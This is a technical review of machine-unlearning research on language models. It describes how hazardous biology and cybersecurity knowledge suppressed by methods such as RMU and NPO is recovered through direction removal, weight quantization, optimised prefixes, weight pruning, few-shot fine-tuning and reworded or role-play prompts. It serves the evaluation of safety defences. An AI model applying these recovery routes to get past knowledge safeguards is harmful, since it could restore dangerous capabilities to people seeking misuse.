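The first term has no built-in stopping point. Cutting the probability of "1948" from 0.95 to 0.01 lowers its logarithm by about 4.6. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the logarithm by another 4.6, even though the model had effectively stopped giving the year by then. Training therefore keeps changing the model and can damage weights that other abilities depend on. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B scored 26.3% on general questions after gradient ascent, where guessing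 scores about 25%.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It is direct preference optimisation with only the half that makes a text less likely. For each text in the forget set, it minimises

(2/*β*) × log(1 + (*P*(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*))^*β*)

where *P*₀ is the original model's probability and *β* sets how soon the brake takes hold. The expression can't fall below zero, so there is little to gain from pushing a text's probability down further once it is already low. With *β* = 1, when the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the push is about 2% as strong as under gradient ascent. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model.

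*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which compares unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text, describes a method called UNDIAL that resembles logit steering but trains the change into the model's weights. UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount *γ* from the original model's logit for the word to forget, then trains the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities. If the original model gives "1948" a probability of 0.95, *γ* = 5 lowers the target to about 0.11.

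Li and colleagues' own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations instead of output probabilities. It picks a random direction *u* before training and keeps it fixed. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the hidden state at one chosen layer towards a large multiple of *u*. On other text, training holds the hidden state near its original value. RMU minimises the average of

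‖*h*(*x*) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(*r*) − *h*₀(*r*)‖²

Here *x* and *r* are tokens from the forget and retain sets, *h* is the hidden state in the model under training, and *h*₀ is the hidden state in the original. The double bars give the length of a vector, *c* is a large number, and *α* sets the weight of the retain set. The target *c* × *u* is the same for every hazardous token, so training would push the hidden states for a sentence about the World Health Organization's founding and one about its budget towards the same meaningless point.

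These formulas score the model's probabilities or its activations. None of them measures whether the weights still contain the information, so a method can meet its objective without removing it.

Two other methods that come up often are TAR and ELM. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to keep further training from restoring the knowledge. ELM trains a model to continue text about the subject as it would if prompted to write as a novice.

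### RMU's first results

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score on WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. After correcting for lucky guesses, the share of biology answers the model knew fell from about 52% to 8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues concluded that unlearning might be a concrete way to reduce malicious use. They had also reported that jailbreaks could not extract hazardous knowledge from a model treated with an earlier method they developed.

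These results were useful to a company that serves a model through an interface, but neither benchmark could show whether unlearning had removed the answers from the model or only garbled its output.

### Noise on hazardous text

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, describes how RMU changed Zephyr-7B. When asked a question about ARM processors that mentioned exploits, the original model gave a fluent explanation, while the RMU model produced fragments and blank lines. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations differed greatly starting at the layer RMU had targeted, and the RMU model's activations also became much larger there. According to the note, the RMU model adds a large random vector, or "junk", to its hidden state when it processes hazardous text and is otherwise almost unchanged.

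To test this, the researchers estimated one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity by averaging the difference between the two models' activations over a set of hazardous prompts. They then stopped the RMU model from writing to either direction, using the same kind of operation that Arditi and colleagues had used to remove the refusal direction.

The model wrote coherent sentences again, and it regained about 71% of its lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' scores, those recovery rates would raise accuracy to roughly 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity, a gain of more than 400 correct answers. Two directions contain far too little information to supply that many answers, so the model must still have held most of the knowledge behind them.

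The repaired model recovered more of its fluency than its knowledge. On one biology question, it wrote a well-formed sentence denying the existence of something the original model had named. The note attributes the accuracy that the model didn't recover to a deeper kind of unlearning. RMU may have turned neurons that once helped with hazardous subjects into sources of junk, which would destroy their earlier contribution. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

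The repair may also have been incomplete. Removing an averaged direction takes out only the noise that hazardous prompts share, and the rest may still have disrupted some answers. The 71% and 45% therefore measure how much this one repair recovered, and the model may have retained more knowledge than that.

Commenting below the note, a WMDP co-author wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and suggested "circuit breaking", the name of a related defence, as a better description.

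The note's author replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of the model, which a jailbreak can evade, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the model's ability to produce the content. That difference matters for someone who can only send prompts. But deleting two directions takes very little work compared with teaching a model biology, so RMU mostly suppressed the biology knowledge rather than removing it.

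### Twenty-three unlearned models

RMU is only one method, and the note examined only one model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, studied a broader sample of public models trained with various methods to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

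After unlearning, the models' accuracy fell towards chance on the standard WMDP test, which compares only the logits of the four answer letters. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. The news site Infobae reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

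The two measures can give different results, for example on a question about the year the World Health Organization was founded. The letter test checks whether a model gives "C" a higher probability than "A", "B" and "D". The text test checks whether it gives "1948" a higher probability than "1919", "1945" and "1950". A model might give "1948" a probability of only 0.03, and so rarely write it in a conversation, but still rank it above the other three years.

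Ranking the correct answer first on most questions is fairly weak evidence that a model knows the answers. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right, so a model that got half right might know only about a third of the answers. A model can also rank the correct answer first for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as its more natural wording. Selecting questions that the original model got right may make this problem worse, because that model may have relied on the same clues for some of them. A model of the same size that had never read about cybersecurity would be a better baseline than 25%.

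The evidence from inside the models is stronger because it also explains how the scores fell. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activity. Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning changed the activity of certain neurons in two main ways.

The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in its input. Here the trigger was text about cybersecurity. According to Infobae, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text after unlearning but stayed weakly active on other text. Their larger contributions to the hidden state acted as noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. The 2024 account of RMU described much the same effect, which has now been found in a wider set of models.

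After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the model seems instead to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. The neurons involved were already active on every kind of text before unlearning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, unlearning raised their activity by a factor of 3 to 50, and by hundreds under TAR. Because these neurons respond to all kinds of text, the damage also extended to text unrelated to cybersecurity.

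*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows on a much smaller scale how an output can drop to zero while the information behind it remains. Many networks pass values through a function that turns every negative number into zero. Suppose a value is 0.6 when some feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Subtracting 1 makes these −0.4 and −0.9, so the function outputs zero in both cases, but the values still differ before it is applied. In the paper's small network, restoring a single constant of this kind partly exposed the hidden feature. The paper does not establish that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

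Shone and Dunlap tested their explanation by restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in several models to their state before unlearning. 凤凰网 reports that some suppressed answers then ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the result depended on which neurons were restored.

Knowledge stored in the restored neurons themselves seems unlikely to explain much of the recovery, even though their earlier state came from the original model. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to contain everything needed to answer a whole set of questions. Restoring neurons requires a copy of the original model, so the experiment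 is useful for finding out where the knowledge went but of little use as an attack.

The companion piece also describes an intervention that did disrupt a model's recall of a fact. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model stopped naming Gabriel García Márquez and instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, who fits the remaining clues. In the 14 unlearned models, by contrast, the correct answer still ranked first on most questions.

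### The other nine models

In the remaining nine models, the correct answer did not rank first on most questions. Some of these models may have lost the knowledge, but evidence suggests that others kept it. On cybersecurity questions, two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted a model's activations in one overall direction. The correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions in these models, so they are probably among the nine. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the share rose to between 72% and 84%.

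Noise can push the correct answer out of first place on both the text test and the letter test while leaving the knowledge recoverable, so low scores on both don't show that the knowledge is gone. If the K-FADE and CUT models are among the nine, then 14 out of 23 understates how many models still held most of their answers.

General damage to the model could explain other low rankings. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* sorts unlearned models into four classes. In the first, almost nothing changed. In the second, the change is partly confined to the target knowledge, and in the third, most of the effect falls on other knowledge. Models in the fourth class are broken throughout, like the Zephyr model after gradient ascent. A broken model ranks answers badly in every subject, so its low score in cybersecurity is weak evidence about what it has forgotten there.

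Even where neither explanation applies, a low ranking doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a different intervention might bring it out. Researchers have recovered unlearned knowledge in other ways, including lower numerical precision, new questions and strategic prompts in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), and fine-tuning in work by Deeb and Roger.

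The figure of 14 out of 23 counts models, several of which may share a method, so it isn't the failure rate of unlearning methods in general. All 23 were public models trained to forget one subject. According to Infobae, the study didn't test whether any of them could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### Knowledge tied to other subjects

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that really erased the hazardous information might do badly on today's tests. A forget set can contain only a sample of what has been written about cybersecurity, and a test may ask about facts outside it. A method that erased exactly the facts in the forget set would leave the others intact and score poorly, while one that taught the model to recognise the subject and scramble its own activations would suppress them all. Tests of this kind therefore favour the backdoor-like behaviour that Shone and Dunlap found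 in the best-scoring methods.

Erasing the wider subject is harder because its facts share parts of the network with harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" to the model's prediction for two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the first fact would also weaken the second.

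The example shows that facts share neurons, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable. A more careful edit might leave the neuron alone and change only what activates it. Inc. Russia's report on the study likewise cautions that the results apply to particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal is impossible. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also suggests that removal is possible, although it required training a new model, which costs far more than editing an old one.

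Some hazardous knowledge is also useful, and this overlap would remain however well researchers understood the neurons. For example, someone who defends a network needs to know how attackers get in. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models may also combine seemingly harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. Including all those pieces in a forget set would also remove useful knowledge of biology or computing. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about methods that control knowledge during pretraining, since some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

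A more hopeful explanation for the failures is that current methods edit the wrong weights. In *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) hypothesise that knowledge remains recoverable partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into the list of numbers that the first layer receives. If they are right, more precise editing could remove knowledge that today's methods only hide. Precision will help less if entanglement is the main obstacle, because an edit will have to either leave some hazardous knowledge in place or damage the knowledge around it. Shone and Dunlap lean towards this second view. They doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge outside its forget set, and propose isolating such knowledge while the model is first learning it.

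## How has unlearned knowledge been recovered without teaching it again?

Rounding a model's weights can undo much of its unlearning. Quantization, as this is called, stores each weight at lower numerical precision to save memory, and people who run open-weight models on modest hardware do it routinely. It teaches the model nothing about the unlearned subject, so any knowledge that returns must still have been in the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

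### How rounding erases an edit

A 4-bit format offers 16 evenly spaced values for each weight, and an 8-bit format offers 256. The spacing, Δ, depends on the number of bits, *N*, and on the largest weight in the group that the software rounds together:

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N* − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight that was originally 0.32:

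| | Original weight | Small edit | Larger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 8 bits | 0.319 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At 4 bits, the software stores 0.3 with or without the small edit, so rounding erases that edit. The larger edit survives because 0.36 rounds up. At 8 bits, both edits survive.

An edit survives if it moves a weight across the midpoint between two stored values, as the move to 0.36 does. It need not exceed the spacing between them, although Zhang and colleagues write that it must. When stored values are 0.1 apart, an edit of 0.02 crosses a midpoint for about one weight in five, and smaller edits do so less often.

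Unlearning edits tend to be small because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, is 0.00001 or less in three common unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Training on a retain set also limits how far the weights move. Rounding the weights therefore leaves the unlearned model close to a rounded copy of the original, which still has the knowledge.

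### News articles, novels and famous people

The 21% and 83% come from experiments with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Zhang and colleagues started with models fine-tuned on this material, then applied versions of gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn it. The table gives the results for the novels. Its two scores measure overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100, the first when the model continues a passage and the second when it answers questions.

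| Model | Passages, full precision | Passages, 4 bits | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
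| NPO with a penalty for drift | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

The model fine-tuned without the novels is the control. Rounding didn't raise its scores, so the text recovered from the other models must have come from their own weights.

The control also shows that "83% retained" overstates how much knowledge returned. A model that never trained on the novels gets about two-thirds of the rounded original's score on questions. On a scale where that model's score is 0% and the rounded original's is 100%, the four unlearned models recovered between 61% and 83% on questions and between 6% and 86% on passages.

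At full precision, two unlearned models scored 0.0 and 0.4 on passages, while the control, which had never trained on the novels, scored 14.3. A model that lacked the text should score about the same as the control, so scores near zero suggest that training had taught these models to avoid it.

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as expected from the arithmetic. More sophisticated 4-bit methods, which use samples of general text to adjust the rounding, gave much the same results as simple rounding. Models unlearned by gradient ascent without any protection for other abilities still scored zero after rounding, but only because the unlearning had wrecked them.

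In a further experiment on famous people, Zhang and colleagues tested a method, close to refusal training, that trains a model to reply that it doesn't know the answer. It cut the score on questions about these people from 76.4 to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3. Gradient ascent gave similar scores, 27.6 before rounding and 49.3 after.

### Whether rounding restores hazardous knowledge

Zhang and colleagues didn't test WMDP, but they did test RMU on the Harry Potter novels. Rounding the unlearned model's weights raised its score on questions about the novels from 0.0 to 29.3. At full precision, though, the model had also scored 0.0 on the material it was supposed to keep, so rounding repaired a broken model as well as restoring what it had forgotten.

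The available tests on WMDP show little or no recovery. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning method's WMDP results stayed about the same after rounding to 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method's average WMDP score went from 24.4% to 25.4% after rounding to 8 bits, still at the level of guessing. But an 8-bit test is easy to pass, since 8-bit rounding rarely restored anything in the earlier experiments. Both papers tested methods they were proposing, so their results are weak evidence about older methods such as NPO. Rounding could plausibly recover WMDP knowledge after unlearning methods that make small edits, but this has not been demonstrated.

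### Edits that survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger edits. Zhang and colleagues' version, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold and edits only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material. Combined with drift-penalised gradient ascent, it cut the rounded model's passage score from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the control's 13.6, but the score on material the model should keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. In another combination, the general trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the training settings.

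Later proposals try to reduce this damage:

- *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) changes a small subset of the weights heavily instead of changing most of them slightly. Rounding to 4 bits had only a marginal effect on forgetting in Llama 2 7B and none in Gemma 7B.
- *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) uses simpler training algorithms. The simplest resisted rounding and retraining better but forgot less to begin with, so the paper combines them with standard ones.
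- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trains a compact set of added weights in place of the full network.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for a setting of the weights whose near neighbours also forget, so that small rounding errors matter less.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounding raised its two scores on forgotten news by 4.7 and 9.4 points, but left both below those of a model that never trained on the articles.

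Surviving rounding doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, because a large edit that covers up knowledge will survive just as well as one that destroys it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so rounding has no edit to erase. The method cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% with almost no loss on MMLU. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the redirection.

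### Five tests of models unlearned on WMDP

The most thorough evidence on recovering hazardous knowledge comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data almost unrelated to the forgotten knowledge.

They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the public RMU model, and they trained another with NPO. For the third they used DPO to teach the model to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics, which gave them a refusal-trained model for comparison. They then tried five ways of recovering the answers:

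- They used the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, to see which answer letter each layer favoured.
- They measured how each layer's activations on hazardous questions differed from the original model's, and removed the average difference while the model ran.
- They ran an automated search for a string of text that raised accuracy when placed before any question.
- They deleted weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions.
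- They fine-tuned each model on five examples from the forget set.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 64.4% in biology and 42.6% in cybersecurity.

| Test | Biology: RMU | Biology: NPO | Biology: refusal | Cyber: RMU | Cyber: NPO | Cyber: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
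| Removing directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 41.6 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Deleting weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuning, five examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Łucki and colleagues restored the RMU model's full original accuracy in biology by removing a separate direction at each layer. The 2024 research note on RMU had removed a single direction throughout the network, which recovered only about 54% accuracy, and attributed the gap to deeper unlearning. Since removing separate directions closed that gap, most of that accuracy was probably never lost. Łucki and colleagues also reached 52.5% to 54.6% without the original model, by estimating the directions from the unlearned model with ordinary text or questions for contrast.

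Deleting these weights raises accuracy because they were interfering with correct answers. They made up only 0.9% of all weights in the RMU model, and 2.0% and 2.4% in the other two biology models.

### What a blank logit lens means

Patil, Hase and Bansal used the logit lens to study whether sensitive facts can be deleted from language models. Łucki and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that knowledge can be recovered after unlearning.

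In their own tests, Łucki and colleagues used the lens to recover some suppressed answers from the refusal-trained model. Its best layer gave the right letter for 48.2% of biology questions, compared with 27.9% for its output. They recovered almost nothing from any layer of the RMU model, and took this as a sign that unlearning clears knowledge from the hidden states more effectively than refusal training does.

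But removing directions from the same RMU model restored every lost point. RMU adds its noise in the early layers, so the later layers probably never finish computing the answer. The lens may therefore find no answer even when the model's weights still contain all the knowledge.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

In biology, four of the five tests recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained model, even though RMU is meant to go further than refusal training. The exception was the logit lens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the refusal-trained model's MMLU score had fallen from 58.1% to 49.7%, while the RMU model's was 57.1%. Some of the accuracy that the refusal-trained model didn't regain may have been lost to general damage.

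NPO resisted recovery best in biology, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in it. It too had reduced the model's general ability, with MMLU down to 52.1%. Removing directions from the NPO cybersecurity model did more damage, lowering its MMLU score to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, which explains its 23.4% in the table. Removing one direction at a single layer instead left MMLU intact and gave 35.0%, a small recovery.

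Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised biology accuracy to 52.7% for the NPO model, 57.0% for the refusal-trained model and 61.6% for the RMU model. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered fully. NPO made the knowledge harder to recover, but the model probably still contained it, because the retain set is very unlikely to have supplied the test answers.

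The prefix results need more caution. Łucki and colleagues tuned the search on six questions, and the same prefix then helped with the rest of the benchmark. But the best prefixes for the RMU model raised its multiple-choice score without always restoring readable conversation, and when the model did converse, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. A later paper, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), ran similar tests on an RMU model. Removing directions gave 61.2% in biology and deleting weights gave 53.9%, both close to the original results. Optimised prefixes gave only 27.4%, no better than asking normally. Repairs inside the network seem reliable, while a prefix's success seems to depend on how well the search goes.

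### Why simple prompts fail against RMU

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about RMU in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions with a fixed set of changes to the wording, such as rewriting a question as a poem, translating it or putting unrelated text in front of it.

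Most of these changes achieved little, except against ELM, which trains a model to write like a novice. With Hindi filler text before the question, an ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored 57.3%, compared with about 30% normally and 66.5% for the original model. Models trained with RMU and TAR showed no comparable recovery. The logits for the four answer letters gave nearly the same accuracy as the models' written answers, so there was little sign that the models favoured the right letter but wrote something else. Linear probes found no useful information in the RMU model's hidden states.

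Jang and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as showing robust knowledge removal. For RMU, this conflicts with Łucki and colleagues' results only if "removal" refers to the weights. If noise disrupts the calculation in the early layers, the hidden states, letter logits and written answer will all be wrong together, and will agree as closely as they would in a model that had lost the knowledge. Removing directions takes the noise away, but rewording a question does not, as long as the model still recognises the subject. Both sets of results fit a model that resists people who can only type questions, but not people who can alter its activations.

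Jang and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. The scoring gave every invalid reply the 25% expected from guessing, which pulled the overall score down to around 30%. The valid replies were clearly better than guesses, but they may come from the questions that RMU disturbed least, so they don't show what the model knows in general.

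The evidence for TAR is weaker. Jang and colleagues note that it did worse than its base model on general questions, so its resistance may partly reflect lost ability. Letter logits can also miss knowledge that shows up in the probabilities of full answers. Infobae reports that this happened in 14 of Shone and Dunlap's 23 models.

RMU also does well when models have to write out answers instead of choosing a letter. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) divides the length of a target answer by the length of the shortest prompt found that produces it. A higher ratio means that the model supplies more of the answer itself. In biology, the median was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. After RMU, the typical prompt had to be about twice as long relative to the answer as it was for the original model. But it was still shorter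 than the answer, which suggests that the RMU model still supplied part of the answer itself.

The ELM result also shows how an average can hide a successful attack. ELM averaged about 30% across all the reworded prompts, but its accuracy on one prompt was nearly double that. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaks achieves. This maximum is a better indication of what a model still knows than the average is.

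### Facts about invented authors

Another test of unlearning used facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then applied six unlearning methods.

Two of the methods add to the prompt instead of changing the weights. They worked poorly as the number of authors to forget grew, so Gupta and colleagues attacked only the four that change the weights. Three of those four scored above 0.91 out of 1 on forget quality, a standard measure that compares an unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. A second language model then wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play, and revised those that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer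 each reply revealed.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None | – | 87.5% |

AltPO is similar to NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers. The attacks succeeded almost as often after unlearning as without it, which looks like clear evidence of suppression. Even prompts that did little more than ask the question directly succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time.

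However, the rates probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. The attacks covered only 40 questions about two authors, and some of the answers are easy to guess. One successful attack elicited the answer that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The judge also counted some invented answers as leaks. An answer that the same author's parents were an architect and a journalist scored 0.739 out of 1, above the success threshold of 0.2, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven.

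Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of replies. That figure may be too low because it depends on word overlap with a reference answer. The measured rate was zero for Arabic and Japanese, but a correct reply in either language might share no words with an English one.

Some knowledge clearly did survive. The NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a training sentence that no one could have guessed, about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Measuring how common this was would require running the same attacks on a model that never learned about the two authors and subtracting its success rate. Computing forget quality already requires such a model, but Gupta and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for it.

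## When knowledge returns after further training, was it remembered or relearned?

An unlearned model that regains its old scores after further training may have kept the knowledge all along or relearned it. In one case from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut a Yi-6B model's score on the material chosen for unlearning from 78.9 to zero. Quantization, prompt attacks and jailbreaks recovered nothing, but further training brought the score back to 78.2. These scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model had lost the knowledge.

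### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test in which the training can't supply the answers. The tester collects facts that the model should have forgotten and that give no clues about one another, splits them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*, then trains the model on *T* and tests it on *V*. Since *T* doesn't reveal *V*, correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

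Training on *T* can bring back *V* if unlearning hid the answers to both groups of questions in the same way, because the training then also undoes whatever was blocking *V*.

For example, a quiz might give four possible years for each of 100 events, including the release of Pac-Man (1980), Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain (1975) and the founding of the World Health Organization (1948). The tester trains on 80 events and keeps back 20, including the last. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone date the World Health Organization. The results might look like this:

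| Model | Correct out of 20, before training | After training on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| Unlearned, knowledge hidden | 5 | 14 |
| Unlearned, knowledge removed | 5 | 5 |
| Never taught the events | 5 | 5 |

The test fails if the facts overlap. For example, if the 80 training events included the organisation's tenth anniversary in 1958, any model could work out that it was founded in 1948.

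### The 88% recovery

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- The years of major events in the 20th century.
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the training subjects had little in common with the tested one.
- WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, cut from 3,260 to 785 to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- The birth years of people with randomly generated names, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

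They trained on 628 questions from each set and tested on another 157. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with retain-set training, RMU, and training on wrong answers. To measure what came back, they calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* / accuracy of the original model on *V*

with both accuracies taken after training on *T*. For the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. When RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on other material down to 25%, accuracy on the events was still high after retraining.

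The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. In the quiz, the model gave 14 correct answers after further training, compared with 16 originally, which is a recovery rate of 88%. After allowing for guesses, it has regained about 82% of what it knew. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 31% from guessing.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar result with other facts and a smaller Llama model. After unlearning, the model got none of the questions about the unlearned facts right. Training on a tenth of those questions raised accuracy on the rest to more than 60% in the worst case.

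The invented birthdays were an exception. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that knew none of them would have a similar rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. Experiments that teach a model invented facts, often about fictional authors, and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

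Another possibility is that unlearning hid each birthday separately, so that practice on some didn't uncover the others. Hidden knowledge would then look like removed knowledge in the test. Deeb and Roger checked for this by teaching a model birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them through changes to only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. The model also had to keep other people's birthdays, which pushed it to hide particular people's birthdays rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test worked in this artificial case, but Deeb and Roger accept that it could miss facts hidden in separate parts of a network.

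The test also doesn't suit skills. Someone who practises half of the exercises in a programming course gets better at the other half, so the exercises can't be split into independent groups.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the material

Facts that look independent may still share patterns that help with guessing. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before the fictional-author questions existed. Training it on 100 to 500 of these questions significantly improved its accuracy on questions about other authors. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably call it recovered knowledge.

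Researchers can account for what the further training itself teaches by giving the same training to a model that never saw the material and subtracting its gain. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays, and the model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. They had no such control for the other three sets, because no Llama model has been trained without text on subjects such as the 20th century. Shared patterns probably explain little of the recovery in those sets, because accuracy returned nearly to its original level.

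The control matters even more with aggressive attacks. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that one attack raised some image classifiers' accuracy on a class they had never seen from zero to as much as 100%. The paper therefore reports the difference between each unlearned model's recovery and that of the never-taught model.

The comparison also needs the whole recovery curve. In Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment, the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a test at that point alone would have missed the surviving ability. Lee and colleagues tested their Korean and arithmetic models after 40 and 500 steps, tried several learning rates, and used the result of the most successful attack at each point. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" quickly regained the answers about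 the fictional authors, while a model retrained without those authors learned the answers more slowly.

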